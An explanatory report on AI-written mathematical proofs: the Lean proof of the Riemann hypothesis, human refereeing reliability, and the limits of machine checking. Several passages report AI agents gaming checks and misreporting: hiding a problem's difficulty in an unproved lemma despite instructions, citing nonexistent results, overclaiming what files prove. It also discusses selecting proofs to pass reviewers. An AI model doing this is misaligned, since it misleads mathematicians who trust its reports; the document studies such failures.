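Readers of Levent Alpöge's proof of 20 November 2026 could not start with a paper, because he did not publish one. He published a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files containing 17.5 million lines. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of those files had any comments. Alpöge explained in the note that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that posting such "slop" would be inappropriate.

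The page count was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge admitted on X three days later that he had made the document long for fun, and puts its real length at 60,000 pages. He apologised, saying he had expected mathematicians to see the humour, and stood by the result, according to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). VnExpress' *Trò đùa của nhà nghiên cứu Anthropic gây phẫn nộ* (2026) reports that many mathematicians were furious. Outsiders could check the code but not the unposted draft, so the press had repeated the number on his word for three days.

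False proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, as Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, so mathematicians had good reason to be wary. They could at least agree on what to check, because eight days earlier Buzzard had published four questions for any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid or exploits a bug.

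The statement was the easiest part, because Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. The definition concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It requires that if zeta is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The definition excludes 1 because the zeta function has no finite value there, but Lean requires a function to return a value for every input.

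Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted this definition, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Mathlib's documentation even included a remark that a proof would be worth a million dollars. Since the definition came from the shared library, neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at Waterloo, also printed all five main theorems and explained why they mean what they should. The other four concern Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. Mathematicians sometimes use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a much larger family of functions, which these theorems don't cover.

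Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished compiling the code the same day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists his results. Lean's kernel accepted every file. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code contains no hidden assumption or unfinished step. Sutherland then exported the proof as 61.6 gigabytes of plain data, which can't run commands or interfere with a checker, and checked it with programs that other people had written. One of them, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes.

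Two older checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, though a newer version of one of them accepted the whole proof. A third checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. None of the checkers found a wrong step.

To answer the third question, the community wrote a separate file containing only the statements and importing only Mathlib. Two programs compared these statements with what the code proves and found an exact match. By 21 November dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

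Claude helped to write the proof and, 虎嗅网 reports, one of the checkers, con-leche. The conclusion doesn't depend on Claude's honesty or competence in either role, because con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept anything false, and checkers by other authors and in other programming languages reached the same result.

### Reading after the fact

Mathematicians were arguing about the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before they had finished checking it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Sutherland called it "an historic moment". It also reports that Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand, since a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, but thought that distilling the ideas would take years. Maksym Radziwill told Quanta Magazine that the four-page note contains "nonsensical statements".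 *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, who had done as much as anyone to promote Lean: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

A year earlier, Jordan Ellenberg had said that he wouldn't count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof, and wouldn't care that it existed. Cutts (2026) recalls this in *AI is turning math into a science* and replies that anyone who accepts Lean as a way to verify proofs has to accept such a proof. De Toffoli and Duede distinguish intelligible proofs, which Ellenberg is asking for, from logical proofs, which Cutts is defending. They side with Ellenberg about what a proof is for, but admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

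People who wanted to understand the argument first had to make it smaller. Jay reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the original code, while the rest builds mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Volunteers hoped to delete unnecessary code, but removing the code that the main theorem never uses would have saved only about 8%. Over several days, the community trimmed the proof by about a fifth.

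On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a complete rewrite in compact and readable editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and the readable edition has about 300,000, or 478,000 with comments and blank lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, but an ordinary computer can compile the compact edition in an hour or two. Rubinstein checked it the next day, and all six kernels he used accepted it. He gives the results in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

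The readable edition then nearly stopped shrinking. Contributors made more than 2,000 further changes over the next two days, but it stayed at about 480,000 lines. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, thinks the effort is stuck and that the next large reduction will require a new mathematical idea. He had been working on one when the rewrite appeared.

Prose explanations lagged further behind. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality about prime powers. The guide is far from a proof on its own, because it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims and relies on the Lean code for some of what it needs. A reader can use it to see the outline of the argument while trusting Lean for the gaps. By December, Jack Thorne was lecturing on the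 argument in Cambridge, to a packed lecture theatre according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

Masullo's manuscript was the kind of proof that Radziwill and Ellenberg prefer, written by a person for people, and Conrad's reading of it had been encouraging. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Masullo himself says the manuscript is far from ready. It may still contain useful ideas despite its mistakes, as Kempe's proof did. But within a day mathematicians could rely on the theorem because of the other proof, which they couldn't read.

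### What ended the doubts

| Case | Main doubt | What ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem | Hand-made diagrams and a program that few could check | A simpler proof | 21 years |
| Kepler conjecture | Calculations that defeated the referees | A formal proof | 16 years |
| Classification of finite simple groups | The missing quasithin case | A new written proof | About 20 years |
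| Liquid vector spaces | The author's fear of a subtle mistake | A formal proof | 19 months from his challenge |
| Unit distance problem | Whether an AI-written argument was right | Reading by specialists | Little or no time after the announcement |
| Riemann hypothesis | Whether 17.5 million unread lines were right | Formal checking | One day |

Mathematicians could check the unit distance argument by reading it because it was short enough and nine capable people wanted to read it. Reading failed for Kepler's conjecture, although capable referees spent years on the proof. The simpler proof of the four colour theorem still needed a computer, but it helped because it was easy to rerun and recheck. In the classification of finite simple groups, rereading could not supply Mason's missing pages, so somebody had to write them.

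None of the formal proofs overturned a theorem that mathematicians had accepted. This is some reassurance about famous, heavily scrutinised results. It is little evidence about ordinary papers, since people chose to formalise these theorems partly because they already believed them.

The order in which mathematicians read and formalise proofs has changed more than the standard of truth. A complete formal proof of the four colour theorem came 29 years after Appel and Haken's announcement, and one of the unit distance result came after 37 days. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal proof came first, and mathematicians have barely begun to read it. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first and more for digesting proofs, until a theorem has "its right proof rather than its first proof". The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules already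 work somewhat like this. It pays its million-dollar prize only for a published solution that has survived at least two years of scrutiny and won general acceptance, so Alpöge and his colleagues still need to write a paper to qualify.

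## How reliable human checking of proofs is

Twelve referees checked Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, but an ordinary paper usually has only one. The reliability of that referee's verdict depends on how often referees accept correct proofs and how often they accept wrong ones, which is called the false-accept rate. Researchers could measure the false-accept rate by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the referees miss. None of the researchers below did that with research papers, so their evidence is indirect.

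### When mathematicians judge the same argument

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, even though the material was far easier than their own research. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to call the argument valid, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Most of those who accepted it didn't change their minds when they were shown a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it.

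That last finding fits poorly with the view of proof as a dialogue, in which a good objection makes people reconsider. Perhaps these mathematicians had already noticed the problem and considered it a gap that any reader could fill. Inglis and colleagues concluded that contemporary mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. If so, a paper's acceptance can depend on which referee the editor chooses.

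But that study used only one argument, so it couldn't show how common such disagreement is. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they regarded both as unusual and knew colleagues might judge them differently. There was a strong consensus on typical proofs that used standard methods. This is good evidence that mathematicians mostly agree about what a proof looks like, but weaker evidence about whether they would notice one false step in fifty pages.

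Referees also agree about whole papers more often in mathematical fields than elsewhere. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010), in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, measured this with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 if two referees agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. If referees would agree on 50% of papers by chance and actually agree on 80%, kappa is (80 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.6. The study used conferences because mathematics journals seldom use two referees. Kappa was 0.78 at a mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where most results are also theorems. It averaged 0.13 in four comparison sets from neuroscience and information science.

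These referees recommended whether to accept a paper, which depends on how interesting it is as well as whether it is correct. At computer science conferences, a referee may write "I did not check the details". So some of the agreement may be about which theorems are worth presenting.

### What referees check

Geist and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about how much a referee should check, six wanted referees to check every proof in detail and five wanted them to check some. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked only some. On average, the editors thought that 52.3% of referees did a good job of checking correctness. The average was 61.3% among editors of top journals and 42.5% among editors of middling ones. These figures are guesses by a handful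 of people, but those people regularly read referees' reports.

The number theorist Melvyn Nathanson wrote that most papers in most refereed journals are not really refereed, because the supposed referee reads the introduction, glances at the proofs and recommends publication if everything seems fine.

The fullest account of refereeing is Greiffenhagen's *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (2024), which draws on interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who worked for publishers, and on 100 technical reports by referees. Editors usually ask for only one technical report, because they think a second would waste too much of somebody's time. A referee typically spends eight to ten hours on a paper and doesn't read it line by line. One described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, knowing from experience that the hard part had to be there. Another read the first part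 of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Line Edslev Andersen had earlier interviewed seven mathematicians about refereeing and found the same habit of concentrating on whatever looks surprising or suspicious.

Reading this way is efficient if the referee knows where proofs of this kind usually go wrong, but it is a poor way to catch mistakes in steps that look routine. Those mistakes are the most likely to remain in the paper, because the author missed them too.

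According to the editors, referees rarely discover an error that destroys a result. More often they find a step they can't follow, and the author fills the gap. Occasionally nobody can settle whether a proof is correct. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, but they couldn't find the mistake. An editor asked for opinions on another paper and got no replies, then learned at a party that this was because specialists doubted the result but hadn't yet found an error. Someone outside the field could not have known about those doubts.

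Editors can also overrule the person who checked a proof. In 1953 an associate editor of the journal *Econometrica* chose the mathematician Cecil Phipps to check a paper in which Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, an economy has prices at which supply matches demand in every market. Phipps strongly objected to publication, but the editors published the paper anyway, as Geist and colleagues recount. They relied on another referee's report of a few lines, with four typographical corrections, and on comments from the associate editor, who had decided not to check the mathematics thoroughly. Economists soon accepted the theorem, and it has held up, but refereeing contributed little to either outcome.

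### How many papers contain errors

In 1935 Maurice Lecat published a list of 500 errors by 330 mathematicians. Philip Davis later repeated an editor's remark that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Neither gives a usable error rate, because Lecat didn't say how many papers contained no errors and the editor made the remark "somewhat in jest".

Counting published corrections doesn't help much either. Castillo-Ramirez writes in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts know about many mistakes nobody has written down. Joseph Grcar and others have also observed that mathematicians often use a published theorem without checking its proof, so many errors go unnoticed.

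Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed all five, but he doesn't know how many errors it missed. One mistake was in a 2023 paper of his own, where the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribes some of the objects involved, though the theorem still seems to be true. Some of the others were fatal, since the AI had found counterexamples to the theorems.

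MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, published a larger study in October 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of its authors, describes it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The team had the model GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians post preprints, and search for explicit counterexamples. A second stage verified each counterexample and classified it by severity. Gehrunger doesn't say whether people or a model did the verifying, which affects how far the totals can be trusted.

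| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| The statement is literally false, but the intended meaning is clear | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error in a central claim | 6% | 1.5% |

The 6% doesn't measure how often referees accept false theorems, because arXiv papers don't have to be refereed, though many later appear in journals. A counterexample shows that a theorem is false as stated, so this method also can't detect a true theorem with a broken proof, like the one in Castillo-Ramirez's paper. The model surely missed some counterexamples, too. The share of papers with a serious flaw somewhere in the argument could therefore be well above 6%.

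The percentages for major errors correspond to 39 of the earlier papers and two of the later ones. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had a major error. Luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, but with only two cases the true rate could easily be half or double 1.5%. The fall in the rate of minor errors is more certain because it is based on more cases, 200 earlier papers and 22 later ones.

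Gehrunger offers two explanations for the fall, and both could be true. He thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which would mean the papers have improved. This fits what colleagues tell him. But more than a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged AI use, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that an AI system wrote. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the later papers to human experts or an unrelated model, and by comparing papers whose authors used AI to write with those whose authors used it only to check.

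### First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tested AI systems in a project called First Proof. They took ten lemmas, or intermediate results used to prove larger theorems, from their own unreleased papers, so the AI systems couldn't copy published proofs. Anyone had a week to try to prove the lemmas. Howlett (2026) reports the results in the Scientific American article *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

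OpenAI and Google each posted responses to all ten problems. Five of OpenAI's proofs and six of Google's appeared to be correct, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, the two companies solved as many as eight problems at least partially. In the team's own tests beforehand, the best public models had solved two. Outsiders who linked several models together to look for each other's mistakes solved one more.

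Howlett doesn't say how many wrong proofs first looked right, which would be more useful here, but he does report that the answers were hard to judge. Some proofs cited a real theorem but overstated what it proves. Others contained a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, said that checking was surprisingly difficult because the models made mistakes that nobody who understood the vocabulary would make. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who wasn't involved, said the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". For the second round, the organisers planned to pay anonymous reviewers to evaluate the entries.

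AI systems have improved a great deal since February, so the scores are out of date. Their proofs may still be just as hard to check, since a stronger system's remaining mistakes are likely to be subtler.

### Why a record earned on human work may not carry over

Referees can save time because a paper contains clues about how carefully its author worked. Greiffenhagen's interviewees check a newcomer's proof more closely than one by someone with a long record of reliable papers, and they also take more care when an expert writes in an unfamiliar field. They become suspicious when the writing suddenly gets careless or the level of detail changes. Effort is also a clue, because few people would spend a year writing fifty pages they didn't believe.

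These clues work because human authors find them hard to fake. Someone who uses the language of a difficult field correctly has usually spent years learning it. But a language model can write as fluently about a wrong step as about a correct one, and it can produce fifty pages quickly. Referees who skip part of an AI-generated proof because it "seems plausible" are relying on a clue that has lost much of its value.

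Inglis and Mejia-Ramos, in *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments*, tested whether knowing who wrote an argument changes how persuasive readers find it. In their first experiment, 190 mathematicians and 194 undergraduates rated three arguments from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness, and a random half of the readers were told who the author was. Mathematicians rated a picture offered in support of a theorem 17 points higher when they knew it was by J. E. Littlewood. Ratings of an informal argument that the digits of π contain a million sevens in a row were about 8 points higher when readers knew it was by Timothy Gowers. Knowing the source made no difference for the third argument, a textbook proof by induction.

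The researchers wondered whether the textbook proof was too simple or its authors too obscure, so they repeated the experiment on 71 mathematicians with a harder proof by the famous mathematician George Pólya. His name made no difference either. In a third experiment, they told 214 mathematicians to consider only the information in the argument, but Littlewood's and Gowers's names still raised the ratings.

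In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a mathematician or a student. Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the author's name matters only when readers still have doubts after reading the argument. If so, the name should not affect how readers judge short proofs they can check completely, but a long research paper almost always leaves some doubt. Testing this with a proof that long may be impractical in an experiment.

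Mathematicians often say they rely on the author's name when judging a proof. Juan Pablo Mejia-Ramos and Keith Weber surveyed 118 mathematicians, and 83% agreed that they are often very confident in a proof in a respected journal because they trust its author. Among 54 mathematicians with refereeing experience, 39% said they do this when they referee, and 41% said they don't.

AI-generated proofs may also have been selected for passing review in a way that human papers rarely are. Suppose a developer has a model repeatedly try to prove a false claim, runs each attempt past an automated reviewer, and publishes the first one that passes. If the reviewer accepts 2% of wrong proofs, and its mistakes on different attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty attempts passes is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The published proof would contain an error that the reviewer missed, and a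 human referee who tends to miss the same kinds of errors would probably miss it too. Training a model to satisfy reviewers could have the same effect, even if no one intends to deceive.

### How the base rate changes what acceptance means

Even if referees judged AI proofs as accurately as human ones, an accepted AI proof could be much less likely to be correct, because a smaller share of the AI proofs submitted may be correct. Suppose an AI system submits 10,000 proofs, of which 100 (1%) are correct, and referees accept 95% of correct proofs and 2% of incorrect ones. They would accept 95 correct proofs and 198 of the 9,900 incorrect ones, so only 95 of the 293 accepted proofs, or 32%, would be correct.

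If a reviewer approves 95% of correct proofs and 2% of incorrect ones, approval multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. Odds of 1 to 99 become 47.5 to 99, so the approved proof is still more likely to be wrong than right.

Papers by human authors are much more likely to be right before refereeing. If 94% of their submissions are right, which is a rough reading of the MathArena figure, then even lax referees who accept 95% of right papers and half of wrong ones would leave about 97% of accepted papers right. Much of refereeing's good reputation may therefore be due to careful authors. That would fit the view of Greiffenhagen's editors, who all said that authors are mainly responsible for correctness.

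A success rate of 1% is plausible for a system that answers every hard question. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). The researchers required answers in Lean so that wrong proofs would be rejected. Epoch AI, the research group behind the test, calls checking proofs in ordinary prose "extremely labor intensive". The model behind OpenAI's October release got a result on about one problem in eleven. The success rate among written proofs can be higher than either figure if a system gives no answer when it fails.

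The next table shows the share of accepted proofs that are correct at different success rates. With two reviewers, both must approve a proof for it to be accepted. The last column assumes that the second reviewer approves half of the incorrect proofs that the first approved.

| Share of submitted proofs that are right | One reviewer | Two reviewers with independent errors | Two reviewers with partly shared errors |
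|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 96% | 48% |
| 3% | 59% | 99% | 74% |
| 10% | 84% | 99.6% | 91% |
| 50% | 98% | Over 99.9% | 99% |

A better generator helps a lot, but only if reviewers can still spot its mistakes. Raising the share of correct proofs from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds that a proof is correct, before review, by eleven. If the new generator's wrong proofs are also more convincing, and the false-accept rate rises elevenfold from 2% to 22%, the two changes cancel out and 32% of accepted proofs are correct, as before.

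A second reviewer who misses exactly the same errors as the first adds nothing, just as with a second AI checker, so the figure stays at 32%. Complete independence isn't realistic either, because some errors are harder to see than others. Anyone can easily overlook a wrong bound in the middle of a long calculation, and two specialists with similar training will probably skip the same standard-looking steps.

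The second reviewer may also be less independent if they know what the first one thought. *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, by Inglis and Aberdein, describes an experiment in which mathematicians' opinions of the aesthetic qualities of proofs tended to conform to other people's. Aesthetic opinions may be easier to sway than judgements about validity, but it would be sensible for editors to keep the first report from the second reviewer.

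### Errors that come out through use

Mathematicians who defend the present system expect that when referees miss an error in an important result, people will find it by using the result. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, mistakes are usually found when somebody applies a theorem or tries to prove it another way, and the person who finds them is most often the author. One interviewee had a paper accepted by *Inventiones Mathematicae*, a leading journal, and then, while correcting the printer's proofs, found a serious mistake that the referee had missed.

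That author withdrew the paper, but someone else proved the result two years later. Defenders can point to many such cases, where the proof was wrong but the theorem was true. The MathArena figures also give some support, since 200 (84%) of the 239 earlier papers with a minor or major error needed only a simple repair. Most of the problems that readers found in the first days after OpenAI's October release were repairable too, but they had checked too little of the release to show that AI mistakes are generally as easy to repair as human ones.

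Even when mathematicians are using a piece of work and examining it closely, though, a dispute over it can take a long time to settle. Quanta Magazine's *A Fight to Fix Geometry's Foundations* (2017) covers one in symplectic geometry. Two mathematicians questioned a classic proof that, according to the magazine, nobody really understood, and mathematicians then argued for years about how much of the field they could trust. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) describes an even longer dispute in Italian algebraic geometry, carried on in a series of articles between 1921 and 1949.

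Hardly anybody uses most papers. Some of the editors' colleagues say it doesn't matter whether a paper that nobody reads is correct, but it does matter when somebody picks the paper up years later and assumes that its theorem is true. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees was supervising a doctoral student who was about to finish. As the student explained his main result at the blackboard, the supervisor realised that it couldn't be true. The student had checked all of his own calculations, but the mistake was in somebody else's published paper.

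## What a passed machine check still leaves to people

The false theorem in that student's thesis could not have had a Lean proof, so citing only formally proved theorems would have protected him. This holds only if the Lean statement matched the theorem he thought he was using. Kevin Buzzard asks four questions on Xena about AI-generated Lean projects: whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers do most of the checking for the last three, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the statement is faithful.

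### Does the statement match?

Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how small a mistake can be. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number. Excluding only the case where a, b and c are all 0 wouldn't fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement needs the condition that a and b are both positive.

This mistake makes the statement too strong, and Lean offers some protection because nobody can prove a false statement. But an AI system allowed to either prove or disprove the statement could disprove it, and a careless reader would conclude that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. Suppose an author requires a, b and c to be positive but accidentally also requires c to be no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ is always bigger than cⁿ, so the proof takes only a line or two, and Lean accepts it under the name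 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems with Lean code, the code states a different result from the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers the corollary an impressive achievement but not the headline result, and OpenAI never claimed that it was. He has the impression that the company published before some of the formalisations were finished.

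Descriptions of formal proofs also tend to claim more than was proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files behind a website that an AI model writes. Six kernels had accepted every file, but AI agents then compared the site's sentences about the files with the formal statements. They corrected thirteen sentences that claimed more than the files prove, and left another twenty for later. Most of those twenty describe a real thing, while the file proves something about a simplified definition of it. An AI model's audit of its own site is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are.

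### Statements that take thousands of lines

Anyone who knows Lean can check a one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Hodge conjecture, a million-dollar problem about the shapes that polynomial equations define, is much harder to state because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. When Buzzard wrote his post, someone had proposed a Lean statement of it for Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems. That proposal needed more than 10,000 lines of new code just to state the conjecture.

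The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the final statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. A reader can skip the other 98%, as Pollack hoped, but 5,600 lines of dense algebra is still a lot to read. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups.

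He thinks the fact that Axiom's code proves its statement is the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is a good argument against one kind of mistake, though it sounds circular. Suppose the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, contained an error and described some other group. The real Monster would then be a finite simple group missing from the list, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false and have no valid proof.

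The argument fails for mistakes that make the theorem easier. If the definition of "simple" left out some simple groups, or the definition of one of the infinite families included groups that don't belong there, Lean would still accept the proof. A separate proof that every group on the list is simple would catch many families that are defined too loosely. Someone with little time should therefore read the general definitions first and leave the sporadic groups until last.

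### Questions that went wrong before the proof began

People who pose problems can also state them ambiguously. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran a Google DeepMind agent on 353 open Erdős problems stated in Lean. The agent solved nine, and after each solution, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture.

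Problems 125 and 741(i) both ask about the "density" of a set of whole numbers. Natural density is the value that the share of numbers up to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows without limit. For the even numbers it is 1/2. Some sets have no natural density because the share never settles. For example, the share of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so this set has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9.

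The agent first proved versions of problems 125 and 741(i) in which "density" meant natural density. People then clarified that problem 125 concerned lower density and problem 741(i) upper density, and the agent solved those versions too. More careful translation could not have prevented the mismatch, because the original wording was ambiguous.

In another case, the team had to ask the person who posed the problem what he meant. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list of open problems is whether two collections of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green then told the team that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search produced a possible counterexample to that version, and the agent proved that it was one.

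The team also tried a mechanical safeguard on 492 open questions from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which the AI model Gemini had translated into Lean statements. Before attempting a question, the agent had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the formal definition produces the first few terms of the sequence. A definition of the primes that wrongly included 1 would fail this test. But the test can't catch a conjecture that defines the primes correctly and then misstates the claim about them, so people still had to review the results. They found 44 proofs of conjectures that were correctly stated and previously unproved.

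Meta tried using other AI systems for most of the review. In spring 2026 its researchers announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code and 45,000 verified items. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the code. Meta's paper said that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but Jack McCarthy could not find one without a fatal error and put the true figure at 0%. Brian Nugent found that the results proved in the algebraic geometry folder were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments concern particular books and are not an audit of all 26. Still, the code had compiled, and in October Hales listed the project among the year's milestones in autoformalisation.

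The website Left to Solve invites people to point AI agents at open problems and promises that a proof checker, "not a person", will decide whether an answer counts. In late November it listed 57,410 open problems, of which 1,939 had Lean statements. It had accepted 368 Lean proofs, all within 24 hours and mostly of known results, but counted no open problems as solved.

A few days later, Richard DeMillo wrote in Number 10's *SP-03* (2026) that thousands of the site's accepted answers needed further judgement, and that many had already been classified as answering the wrong question. He added that the press was repeating a headline figure of 2,616 solved problems. DeMillo is a party to this dispute and doesn't say how many answers were classified this way, so the share of answers that address the wrong question remains unknown. But the site's own November figures are enough reason not to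 count an accepted proof as a solved open problem.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) compares this difficulty with the philosopher James Fetzer's argument in the 1980s that a formal proof about a program can't guarantee how a physical machine will behave. In AI-generated mathematics, a formal proof can't guarantee that the statement it proves matches what mathematicians mean by a conjecture. The number of certified claims also no longer depends on how many people are willing to produce them, but someone still has to judge each new statement.

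### Compiling the code and finding out what it proves

Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He downloaded the 13 million lines of Lean, isolated them from the rest of his computer in case the code did something harmful, and tried to compile them. His machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about its work until he had seen the code compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

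A proof that has passed a machine check can also stop compiling when the checker is updated. The audit at Artificial Wasteland found that two of the 26 files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, though the files hadn't changed. Of the site's 25 sets of instructions for rerunning the proofs, 24 did not name a version, so a reader who followed them would have used whichever one was installed. The theorems were still true, but two of the proofs needed repairs before a reader with current software could check them.

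Code that compiles may still fail to prove its headline theorem, because Lean allows authors to mark gaps and add axioms. The gaps in AI-written drafts tend to be serious. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that, in failed attempts, their agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words. It did this even when explicitly told not to. In other drafts, the agent left a lemma unproved and cited it as an established result, but the team found that no such result existed. A referee skimming a prose version might well have accepted the citation. Lean reports both kinds of gap to anyone who asks for a list of what the proof assumes.

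People also have to interpret that list. After a Lean update, eight theorems in the audited files also depended on the axiom of choice, because Lean had begun to use a different proof of a basic fact about numbers. Most mathematicians accept this axiom, so their confidence in the theorems need not change. But the site's promise that the proofs did not use it was now false, which would matter to readers who wanted to avoid the axiom.

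### A proved theorem beside an unchecked argument

Answering yes to all four of Buzzard's questions still doesn't show that a paper's written argument is right. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate this with a school-level example, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and says that both factors are never negative in that range. The factorisation is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, whereas p(0) is 1, and the second step is wrong because x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They gave this argument to ChatGPT and asked for a version in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a proof that compiled. The theorem is true and now has a formal proof, but the argument they supplied is still wrong.

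Bastounis and colleagues then looked for similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that a smoothly moving fluid, driven by a suitable outside force, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. It published a paper and a Lean proof together. Bastounis and colleagues describe two places where the paper differs from the Lean proof.

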